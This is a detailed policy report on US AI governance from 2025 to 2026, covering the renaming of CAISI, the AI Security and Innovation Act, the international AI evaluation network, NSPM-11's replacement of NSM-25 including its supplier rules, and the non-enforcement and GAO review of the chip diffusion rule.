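By late October 2026 the government had renamed CAISI again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as part of a wider change in official language. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that federal agencies had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though some experts considered the new term more aspirational than accurate.

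Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political appointees would soften or suppress unwelcome findings. Others thought a closer connection could bring the centre more attention and money. Both are possible, but an informal arrangement makes it harder for Congress or the public to see who decided to change or withhold a result.

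### The 2026 bill

Congress has still not given the centre a basis in law. The closest attempt since 2024 is the AI Security and Innovation Act. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the earlier House bill, proposed it in June 2026. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action after that vote.

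The bill would require the commerce secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. The text, in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), contains several answers to earlier disputes:

- **Regulation.** The centre could not make or enforce rules. No government, federal or local, could use information that a company gave the centre to regulate the related activity.
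- **Influence.** The director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy that involved several agencies, and could send advice directly to the National Security Council.
- **Publication.** The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to.
- **Foreign partners.** The centre could share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in countries classed as adversaries.

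The second provision would make it harder for the White House to leave the centre out of decisions like those on Mythos and Fable. The third would do little to end the silence, because the commerce secretary would choose the director through the head of NIST, and the director could keep reports private. The bill would allow, but not require, work with the international network.

The protection would also be temporary, because the bill's provisions on the centre would expire five years after becoming law. The bill authorises $20 million a year through fiscal 2032, but if Trump signed it in December 2026, the provisions would lapse in December 2031, about nine months before the funding authorisation ended. Congress would also have to provide the money separately each year.

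Obernolte called $20 million insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer attributed the lower figure to a House rule that stopped the committee from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The bill also limits the centre to 15 technical experts hired under special pay rules, and Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove that limit.

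A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would move CAISI out of NIST and let it license independent organisations to audit AI models. Frontier companies would have to use a licensed auditor, though they could ignore its recommendations. The draft gives some support to Ted Cruz's warning that voluntary standards could lead to regulation. Most Democrats objected to another provision, which would override many state AI laws, and the draft has made little progress.

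### The network without American leadership

Members of the international network held two more joint tests in 2025, both without the United States. Singapore led the first, in February, which tested two open models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The teams used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about five kinds of harm, such as violent crime and invasion of privacy. They found that safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and that the reliability of an AI system used to mark the answers also varied by language. They also found that a literal translation could miss the cultural meaning of a prompt.

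The second test, whose results appeared in July, examined AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led the work on cyberattacks. Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because they may take many steps and use several tools to finish a task. The teams therefore focused on how to run the tests fairly, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes had done in 2024, and drew few conclusions about the models.

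Members met again in San Diego in early December 2025, during the NeurIPS research conference. They renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* noted that the British institute had already changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name that February. This was four months before Lutnick renamed the American institute. No published account shows that Washington demanded the network's new name.

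The United States remained one of the ten members, and the meeting took place there. The UK government did not list the officials who attended, so it is hard to tell how active the Americans have been in the network. Their absence from the two joint tests is a sign that they were doing less than in 2024.

In February 2026, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out eight areas of agreement among the members. Several address problems from the first joint test. The members agreed that evaluators should decide in advance whether to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary use, and choose prompts and settings to match. Evaluators should also report those choices so that others can repeat the work, state how uncertain their results are, and consider different languages and cultures.

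They left five questions open:

- whether a test should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm;
- which tests to run when money and time are short;
- how much information to share;
- how closely evaluators should follow a standard report template;
- how to test a complete AI product, with its tools and other software, as well as the model inside it.

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes papers on three of these questions that members had ready by their 2026 meeting in Seoul. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete products in realistic conditions. France's institute recommended starting with the decision that a test is meant to inform, then running quick checks to see whether a longer investigation is worthwhile. Canada's institute argued for disclosing a test's purpose and method but withholding dangerous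 data and new ways of defeating safeguards. CAISI could use the Canadian approach to publish more without giving attackers much help.

The network also completed its first good-practice guide, written for independent organisations that test AI models. It covers how to choose a benchmark, bring out a model's full abilities, make results comparable and keep records that help find mistakes. The section on comparability deals with settings and scoring, two causes of the differing results in 2024. The guide builds on NIST guidance, so American technical work still shapes the network even though the United States no longer leads it.

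### How much of the original purpose survived

The network clearly continues three of the four parts of its founding mission: research, testing and shared guidance on interpreting results. The fourth part was helping countries at all levels of development to take part. Recent British accounts of the network do not list this as a separate aim, though Kenya is still a member and the agreement on languages serves a similar purpose.

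The larger change concerns risk. The members issued a joint statement on it in November 2024, but by early 2026 they could not agree on whether evaluations should always use a model of how harm might occur. Some pointed out that many useful tests, such as public capability benchmarks, do not measure risk. However, a government deciding whether a model is safe to release needs some account of the harm it is trying to prevent.

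MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the name change, but the members' work shows more clearly what changed. The members still study safeguards, cyberattacks and dangerous information. The 2024 statement was about judging risks, but they now more often describe the purpose as building trust so that people will adopt AI. The network looks like the same group with a narrower and more technical programme.

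The evidence for continuity at the American institute is mostly in its people and daily work. Paul Christiano, whose warnings about an AI takeover had made him a target for the institute's critics in 2024, was still its head of AI safety in July 2026. The institute also continued to test for chemical, biological and cyber risks. The argument that it has become a different body rests on how officials treat the results, which they can now withhold from the public. Senior decision-makers also seem to have paid the results little attention, even when deciding whether Americans and their allies could use a particular model. The technical work survived better than the institute's independence, which Biden's officials had never secured in law.

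## June 2026: the national security memorandum is replaced

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026, three days after his order on testing frontier models. NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, Biden's memorandum of October 2024, which had been in force for about nineteen months, nearly seventeen of them under Trump.

### Nineteen months under NSM-25

Every deadline in NSM-25 had passed by June 2026. The last, for guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research, was 17 April 2026. Outsiders can't check agencies' compliance with most of the deadlines. Much of the intelligence work was secret, and the AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, for example, had to send their yearly findings to the president through the national security adviser, not to the public.

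Some of the testing work continued. The TRAINS Taskforce was still active in May 2026, and the institute kept testing models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers.

Other parts of NSM-25 seem to have lapsed without anyone amending the text. The memorandum required the institute's tests to also cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate. The mission that Trump's officials later gave the institute focuses on security and foreign models. Shaw had described this kind of lapse in January 2025.

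The best evidence on the Pentagon comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 Government Accountability Office audit of the department's "Responsible AI" programme. The programme grew out of ethical principles adopted in 2020 and is older than NSM-25, but it covers much of the same ground as the companion framework, including testing, staff training and human responsibility for decisions.

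The programme's main coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of the audit. Agencies were supposed to start following the framework's minimum practices for high-impact AI on 22 April 2025, during that gap. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO they had run into problems during those months that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Air Force, for instance, was building its own system for governing AI and had trouble finding out what others were doing. The meetings stopped before Trump took office, so the change of president does not explain why the gap began.

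The programme was also understaffed. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office running it had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. By then the department had recorded 378 uses of AI. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in a 2022 plan were still unfinished in April 2026. About 55 per cent were complete, against a target of 76 per cent for the previous fiscal year. The office counted finished tasks but had no measure of whether they were making AI systems more trustworthy.

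These figures are indirect evidence, because GAO was not auditing compliance with NSM-25. The Army or the Navy could have followed the minimum practices without the council's help, but the central office had very few people to help them or to notice if they didn't.

The Pentagon's priorities were moving the same way. In August 2025 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, placed the department's chief AI officer, who had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the research and engineering chief. Feinberg's memo presented the move as a way to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). In January 2026 the department issued an AI strategy calling for an "AI first" fighting force. GAO describes the strategy as redefining Responsible AI to mean using models "free from usage policy constraints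 that may limit lawful military applications". This definition addressed limits that suppliers placed on agencies, whereas responsible use in the companion framework had mostly meant limits that agencies placed on themselves.

For the intelligence agencies it is hard to establish even this much, because most of what they do with AI is classified.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to its systems, and turned to other firms. The dispute went to court. This account comes from *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves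 Unresolved*, a pair of essays by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks.

The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits. The government already had rules on both subjects, but it could rewrite them. A Pentagon directive set its policy on autonomous weapons, and the companion framework, which a committee of senior officials could amend, contained some of its limits on surveillance. A limit in the contract would have stayed in place until Anthropic agreed to remove it.

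The Pentagon reasonably objected that voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and that a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will be available. But "all lawful purposes" settles less than it appears to, because the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, thought the dispute had left open whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should set the limits.

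The White House's *Fact Sheet* blamed NSM-25, Biden's memorandum, for "ideological mandates" and "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The White House did not mention Anthropic when it explained why it was replacing the memorandum. The charge about dependencies does not fit the text. If the Pentagon came to rely on one company, it did so despite NSM-25, which had told a working group on buying AI to help inexperienced firms compete so that the government would have "access to a wide range of AI systems".

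Horowitz called the dispute the "obvious subtext" of the new rules on suppliers, and their wording supports this. The rules deal with companies that withhold or switch off a system the military depends on, a problem that NSM-25 did not address. The dispute explains much less of the rest of NSPM-11, which covers computing power, training and recruitment. More than a year earlier, Trump had ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's 2023 order, including NSM-25, so he would probably have replaced the memorandum anyway. Without the dispute, however, the new one would have looked different and might have come later.

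### Section 3(f) and the four pillars

One sentence in section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". Trump did not define "associated guidance". The phrase must cover the companion framework, which the White House had issued with NSM-25 and which had no other basis. It is less clear whether the rescission also cancelled the policies that individual agencies had written to carry out the framework. Under section 3(e), agencies are to update their policies once new guidance arrives, which suggests that the old ones stay in place until then.

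The rescission took effect immediately, but officials had 90 days to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. For at least those three months, agencies had no common list of prohibited uses and no common minimum practices.

Trump organised the new policy around four pillars:

- **Adoption.** Agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay.
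- **Adaptation.** They should normally adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own only where security or the mission requires it.
- **Assurance.** The systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Steerable" means that people can shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and "controllable" means that they can monitor it and correct it.
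- **Accountability.** Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance.

### The rules for suppliers

Under the assurance pillar, agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on, disable it, degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

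The wording is stricter than an ordinary promise of service because it forbids a company from having the *capability* to do these things. A company that runs a model on its own servers can always switch it off, even if a contract forbids it. To meet the literal requirement, an agency would have to run the model on machines it controls. It might also need to approve any significant update, which could delay security fixes, but it would know that it was using the version it had tested.

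Trump did not expressly forbid suppliers from setting conditions on how agencies use their models. But an official who wanted to could read the clause against "preventing use" as covering a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks.

Section 3(b) enforces the policy by requiring agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The requirement also covers companies working as subcontractors. Agencies can terminate for default, on the grounds that the supplier is at fault, or for convenience, which requires no fault and normally means paying for work already done.

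In its introduction to the essays, the Council on Foreign Relations said that agencies must drop companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. Such companies are the most likely target, but the pillars also cover ideological bias, prompt access to the newest models and reliability, so officials could invoke section 3(b) in many kinds of dispute. The word "repeatedly" gives suppliers some protection, since a single refusal should not be enough. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected agencies to turn the pillars into contract terms and advised suppliers to watch for them.

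An agency head can use a waiver of up to a year to keep a company as a supplier, for instance for urgent operations, testing or sharing intelligence about threats. The agency head must report each waiver to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The companion framework had also allowed one-year waivers, but those let an agency skip a safeguard.

The waivers ease a conflict between two parts of the policy. Trump wants agencies to have the best models without delay, but the conduct of one of the few companies that make them prompted the rule. Horowitz asked how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. The White House has given no public answer beyond its preference for several suppliers.

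### Autonomous weapons

Section 3(a) gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and requires annual reviews after that. The directive dates from 2012, and its last known revision is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It assigns responsibility for developing and using weapons with autonomous functions and sets guidelines to make failures less likely and less harmful.

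Trump gave few instructions on the new version's content. It must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit the four pillars. Crowell & Moring thought the update might radically change American policy. But Horowitz, who had worked on military AI at the Pentagon, said officials had already been expecting an update and technological change justified one. He added that a clearer text would help because the public now closely read a document written for officials.

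Outside experts mostly wrote about definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued that the directive should treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, because a program that combines sensor data, selects a target and decides when to strike matters as much as the drone that carries the explosive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* proposed only tightening terms that people often confuse, such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The CSIS proposal would have the larger effect, because it could bring a lot of software that now only advises commanders under the weapons rules.

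### Testing

NSM-25 and NSPM-11 both order tests, but largely for different purposes. The tests in NSM-25 were mainly meant to show whether companies' models could help an attacker, while those in NSPM-11 concern the systems that national security agencies use.

Section 5(f) gave the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems and checking that they keep working. Section 5(e) required them to write a joint strategy for managing risks, with basic security practices for every agency. A separate plan for computing power was to include an AI test range, if Congress provided the money.

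NSM-25 had already left each agency to decide whether a system was suitable for its own secret work, and the institute never had that job. Nguyen was therefore only partly right to describe the change as bringing testing in-house from a civilian standards body. Trump standardised the agencies' own testing, which Biden had left more scattered, and dropped the tests of what models could do in the wrong hands. NSPM-11 does not mention the institute, and Trump did not address the memorandum to the commerce secretary, who oversees the institute.

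The order of 2 June replaces some of what was lost by setting up classified tests of models' cyber abilities, but it does not replace NSM-25's deadlines and yearly reports on nuclear and radiological risks. The Energy Department can continue testing models for those risks under its own powers, but the president no longer requires this in a public document.

### The two memoranda compared

The table treats NSM-25 and its companion framework together, since section 3(f) cancelled both.

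| Subject | Biden, October 2024 | Trump, June 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI by defence and intelligence agencies | Speed up, with safeguards | Speed up and remove unnecessary barriers | Kept, with more emphasis on speed |
| Buying AI | Working group to propose simpler rules and wider competition | Agencies to update their procedures and use several suppliers | Kept, with a more direct order |
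| Sharing models between agencies | Share where possible | Set up joint exchanges of data and models | Kept and strengthened |
| Computing power | Plan facilities with large-scale AI in mind | Plan secure computing centres and a test range | Kept and expanded |
| Protecting American AI from spies | Review intelligence priorities; help companies as necessary | Form partnerships to share intelligence, vet staff and protect data centres | Kept and expanded |
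| Recruiting and training government staff | Required | Required, plus a reserve of outside experts | Kept and expanded |
| Visas for skilled foreigners | A national security priority | No provision | Dropped |
| Computing power for academic researchers | Continue an existing pilot | No provision | Dropped |
| Human responsibility for military AI | Responsible human chain of command | Constitutional chain of command | Kept |
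| Tests of whether public models are dangerous | Institute, NSA and Energy Department | No provision; separate order covers cyber tests | Dropped from the memorandum |
| Tests of systems agencies use | Each agency, under the framework's minimum practices | Standard methods from the Pentagon and intelligence chiefs | Changed |
| Prohibited uses | Detailed list, including automated asylum decisions | Censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance | Mostly dropped |
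| High-impact uses | Minimum practices, with a published count of waivers | Left to a new governance policy | Dropped until the policy appears |
| Autonomous weapons | Existing Pentagon directive | Update the directive and review it yearly | Changed |
| Suppliers able to disable systems | No provision | Forbidden; agencies must end contracts with repeat offenders | New |
| Work with allies | Strategy on international norms | Strategy on threats from foreign AI | Changed |

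Shaw's forecasts from January 2025 were fairly accurate, judging by the table. As he expected, the measures against foreign threats survived and the provisions on discrimination did not. He also thought Trump might name China openly, but NSPM-11 refers only to adversaries and competitors.

The most practical addition on foreign threats concerns distillation attacks, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Among these threats, NSM-25 had focused mainly on the theft of model weights and training methods. Distillation requires stealing neither, so ordinary computer security offers little protection against it.

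### Continuity or lost safeguards

Commentators have disagreed sharply about how much changed between the two memoranda. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from careful governance to rapid adoption. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomed NSPM-11 on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned to put Biden's institute into law.

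Horowitz, who had served in Biden's Pentagon, found "more continuity than change" on policy that affects the security agencies. He pointed in particular to the principle that human commanders must answer for what AI does, which experts from both parties had long argued for. The texts support his finding. The 2024 White House framework had also placed military AI within a "responsible human chain of command and control", and Trump kept or extended Biden's policy in most of the table's rows on adoption, security and staff.

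The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit that campaigns for privacy, concentrated on the companion framework. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC objected that Trump had cancelled the framework's prohibited uses, high-impact category and minimum practices without providing anything similar. It said NSPM-11 instructed agencies to respect constitutional rights but gave them little guidance on how to do so.

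EPIC was right about the text as Trump signed it, although EPIC did not discuss the governance policy that officials had 90 days to write. Some of the lost bans had little effect because they covered conduct that was already illegal, but others went further than the law. NSPM-11 does not forbid agencies from letting software make the final decision on an asylum claim, and it does not require rigorous testing before the military relies on AI to estimate civilian casualties. It does not mention nuclear weapons. It also does not repeat the framework's requirement that military AI follow a 2023 international declaration on responsible use, although the declaration still exists.

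EPIC also objected that the accountability pillar refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", even though constitutional protections cover many non-citizens in the United States too. A presidential memorandum cannot take those protections away, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to obey the law. But the wording could still affect an agency's daily work, because an analyst looking for a rule on a permanent resident's data would find less guidance than before.

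Horowitz compared the aims of the two memoranda and did not discuss the framework's bans, while EPIC dealt almost entirely with those rules. Horowitz's description is more useful to a Pentagon official buying a new model, but EPIC's matters more to somebody whom an agency has wrongly labelled a suspected terrorist, because the framework had required testing, monitoring and a named chain of responsibility when AI was used for such decisions. Those requirements were the largest part of the policy that Trump removed, though agencies may not have followed all of them, given the Pentagon's staffing problems.

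Horowitz himself doubted that a policy based on accountability would work if the people enforcing it did not respect checks on their power. He and Nguyen wanted Congress to play a larger role. Nguyen proposed putting the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, the revised weapons rules and money for independent testing into the annual defence and intelligence bills. This would also address part of EPIC's complaint, because a later president could not cancel a statute by signing a memorandum.

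### The follow-up documents

NSPM-11 contains 11 deadlines, against 30 in NSM-25, and all of them had passed by December 2026.

| Due | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | Update the autonomous weapons directive | Defense secretary |
| 3 September | Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; White House budget director |
| 3 September | Classified annex | Not named |
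| 3 September | Plan for computing power | President's science adviser; budget director |
| 3 October | Update procedures for buying AI | Pentagon and intelligence agencies |
| 3 October | Partnerships to protect companies' AI | Pentagon, Energy Department, intelligence director, NSA |
| 3 October | Joint exchanges of data and models | Same four |
| 3 October | Begin setting up a reserve of outside experts | Director of the federal personnel office |
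| 3 October | Training curriculum | Pentagon and intelligence director |
| 3 October | Strategy on risk and basic security practices | Pentagon, intelligence director, NSA |
| 3 October | Standard testing methods | Pentagon, through the NSA, and intelligence director |

The weapons directive should be the easiest of these to track, because the Pentagon published the 2023 version. By early December, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of a new one. The Pentagon may have finished a draft without releasing it.

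Meanwhile the department went ahead with the weapons. On 30 September the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone operations (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). If the 2023 directive is still in force, the new command is being organised under rules the president ordered the Pentagon to replace by September.

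The governance policy matters most for EPIC's objection, and it is unclear whether officials have issued it. On 12 June, a week after giving the committee the task of helping to write the policy, Trump signed NSPM-12, on the cybersecurity of national security systems. NSPM-12 re-established the committee and cancelled a 1990 directive on the security of those systems, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*.

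Trump told the policy's drafters to stay as close as was appropriate to Vought's April 2025 memorandum on civilian agencies. Vought kept most of the safeguards for high-impact AI, so a policy modelled on his memorandum would restore many of the framework's minimum practices. It would probably not restore the list of prohibited uses, because Vought's approach is to manage risky uses rather than ban them.

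The status of the other documents is also hard to judge from outside. The annex is secret, and two White House officials review the testing methods before any publication. Several of the remaining tasks, such as the joint exchanges and the company partnerships, need not produce a public document.

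## May 2025 to November 2026: the diffusion rule goes unenforced and is then repealed

Trump ended Biden's national security memorandum with one sentence, but his officials took 18 months to repeal the diffusion rule after announcing that they would not enforce it. During that time the rule remained legally in force, although the agency in charge of it had told its staff not to apply it.

### The announcement of 13 May 2025

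Companies were due to start complying with the diffusion rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" in a press release and said it had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce it. The department promised to publish a regulation repealing the rule and, at some later date, a replacement.

GAO later noticed that Commerce had published two versions of its announcement. In a PDF dated 12 May, the department said it had "initiated" a rescission, and on a web page dated 13 May, it said it had "announced" one. Neither version changed the regulations, but Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a law firm's note from ten days later, describes the rule as already rescinded.

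BIS could have repealed the rule that same week, because export controls need no advance notice. But a repeal has to specify what text is removed and what replaces it, and officials had not agreed on a replacement. Morrison Foerster wrote that the outline of the new regime was not fully established. By issuing a press release, officials could stop the rule before the deadline and decide later what would replace it.

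BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. One warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export law, because BIS presumed that Huawei had obtained them in violation of the controls. Another explained when a company might need a licence to supply chips, or access to them, for training AI models that could serve Chinese military or weapons programmes. The third listed warning signs that a buyer might be passing chips on to China. All three concerned China, and none set limits for countries such as Poland or India, whose ranking under the diffusion rule had caused most of the diplomatic trouble.

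### Agreements with the Gulf states

Trump was in Riyadh on the day of the announcement. Nvidia and Humain, a new AI company owned by the Saudi state, announced a plan for Nvidia to supply 18,000 advanced chips as a first instalment. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a data-centre campus that could eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. According to press reports, the Emirates could receive up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, mostly for American companies' data centres there. The diffusion rule would ordinarily have limited a country to a tenth of that number over three years.

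After the announcements, BIS still required export licences for advanced chips going to both countries, as it had since 2023. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain and the Emirati company G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

At a low estimate of 36,000 TPP per chip, 35,000 chips come to 1.26 billion TPP, about 1.6 times the national ceiling for unapproved buyers. But an operator with national approval under Biden's rule could have owned that many by mid-2026 at the latest. The quantities Commerce licensed in 2025 were therefore not far from what Biden's officials had been prepared to allow.

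Biden's officials had published a default limit for each middle-group country. Trump's officials dropped these limits and negotiated with the countries that wanted the largest clusters. The change suited governments with cheap energy, a great deal of money and access to the president. It also suited Poland and Portugal, whose companies could again buy chips without Washington's permission. But nobody outside the talks could tell in advance how many chips a government might get or what it would have to promise.

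### A rule still in the code

The diffusion rule replaced text in the Code of Federal Regulations, and BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the rule did not restore the old text. This caused serious problems because BIS had used the rule to rewrite earlier controls on China as well as to add new controls.

The control dated from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. It required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent was based there, wherever the company operated. For example, supplying these chips to a Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company required a licence.

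In January 2025, BIS moved this requirement for the most powerful chips from section 744.23 of the regulations to section 742.6 and merged it into the new worldwide requirement. The Malaysian subsidiary now needed a licence simply because every buyer outside the United States did, unless an exemption applied. Then BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement. With the old wording gone and the new wording supposedly unenforced, an exporter could reasonably wonder how much of the original requirement still applied. This doubt affected only the ".a" chips, the most powerful category and the one where the control mattered most, because the transfer that BIS later described did not cover the weaker ".b" chips.

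The department sent a draft replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March without publishing it, so the diffusion rule stayed in the code.

### Could Chinese-owned firms buy chips without a licence?

On Friday 29 May 2026, an unsigned paper began to circulate in Washington. Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters, who saw a copy, quoted its claim that "the floodgates have quietly opened". The fear was that subsidiaries of Chinese companies in places such as Singapore and Malaysia had spent a year buying American chips that their parent companies could not buy at home. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that administration officials had the same fear about Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

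BIS replied on the Sunday with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It said it had received questions about whether it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement, and confirmed that it was. According to BIS, the May 2025 decision had covered only the "new compliance requirements" in the diffusion rule, so it had never stopped enforcing the older requirement for Chinese-owned companies. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) gave clients the same explanation of how the requirement had moved.

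The guidance left a good deal in dispute. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, described officials arguing that week over whether their own policy had created the gap. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, drew attention to a clause allowing genuine data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had. It inferred that American firms had been selling to Chinese ones illegally. Lawyers quoted by the *South China Morning Post* saw a clarification of existing law, while Beijing criticised the move, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

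BIS was right that the text had required a licence all along. But the same paragraph of the regulations required one for a shipment to a bank in Warsaw, which BIS had openly ignored for a year, and the wording does not distinguish the two cases. Exporters could learn only from BIS which requirement it still enforced, and BIS seems not to have said so clearly until 31 May 2026. Some sellers may have been taking advantage of this, but others could have made an honest mistake.

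The number of chips sold this way is unknown. One source in the chip industry told Reuters that it was in the hundreds of thousands. If that is right, Chinese companies obtained more chips this way in a year than smugglers brought into China in 2024, which the Center for a New American Security put at 140,000 in its middle estimate. But the figure comes from one anonymous person, and the clause about existing data centres shows only that BIS thought some such sales were possible.

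Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed to a second gap (Tom's Hardware, *US closes loophole*, 2026). The guidance did not make clear whether BIS was also enforcing the extra checks foundries such as TSMC had to make on AI chip orders. If it was not, a Chinese subsidiary abroad might have had a foundry make its own chips instead of buying Nvidia's.

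### GAO's decision

In November 2025, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked GAO whether the press release was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. GAO ruled on the question in decision B-337935 on 12 May 2026, nineteen days before the guidance.

GAO treated the press release's two announcements separately. It agreed with Commerce that the planned repeal was not yet a final action, because the department had not taken the formal steps a repeal required and GAO knew of none under way. An internal White House review, such as the one in February, is not one of those steps. The refusal to enforce, however, was complete on the day Commerce announced it.

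The Act's definition of a rule covers agency statements that apply generally, have future effect and carry out policy. The announcement came from an agency, applied to everyone the diffusion rule covered, and reversed the previous administration's policy from that day on. The Act exempts three kinds of rule, of which only the third was open to much dispute: those aimed at named parties, those on an agency's management or staff, and those on internal procedure that do not substantially affect the rights or duties of outsiders.

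Commerce made three arguments. First, it said the press release was not final under the test in *Soundboard Association v. FTC* (2018), which counts an agency action as final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO answered that the test determines when a private party may sue and has no bearing on what Congress may review.

Second, Commerce said it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO found that the instruction was not provisional, because Commerce had not asked for comments or offered a draft.

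Commerce's third argument relied on GAO's own precedents. GAO had earlier exempted a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who crossed the border illegally, and a decision to end a programme that sent migrants back to Mexico to await their hearings. Commerce said its announcement was the same kind of decision. GAO replied that those policies had not changed people's rights and duties under immigration law, whereas Commerce had in effect suspended a whole set of licensing and reporting duties.

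On balance GAO had the stronger argument, although that distinction is less clear than it suggested. The duties in the diffusion rule had not formally changed either, and GAO had also exempted a 2023 Education Department decision to suspend penalties for twelve months for borrowers who missed student loan payments. But those borrowers still owed the money, interest kept building up, and the penalties were due to return after a year. Commerce set no end date and treated the duties as though they had already ended. It had also told GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the matter was internal.

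GAO's decision had little binding force, because GAO cannot order an agency to submit a rule or annul one. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported that BIS had not sent the press release to Congress or said whether it would. The decision allowed Congress to vote to disapprove the non-enforcement policy, but Trump could have vetoed the resolution. Disapproval would also have pushed BIS towards applying the diffusion rule, which few Republicans wanted. Even a successful resolution would not have obliged BIS to bring a case against any particular exporter, and BIS could still have repealed the rule at any time.

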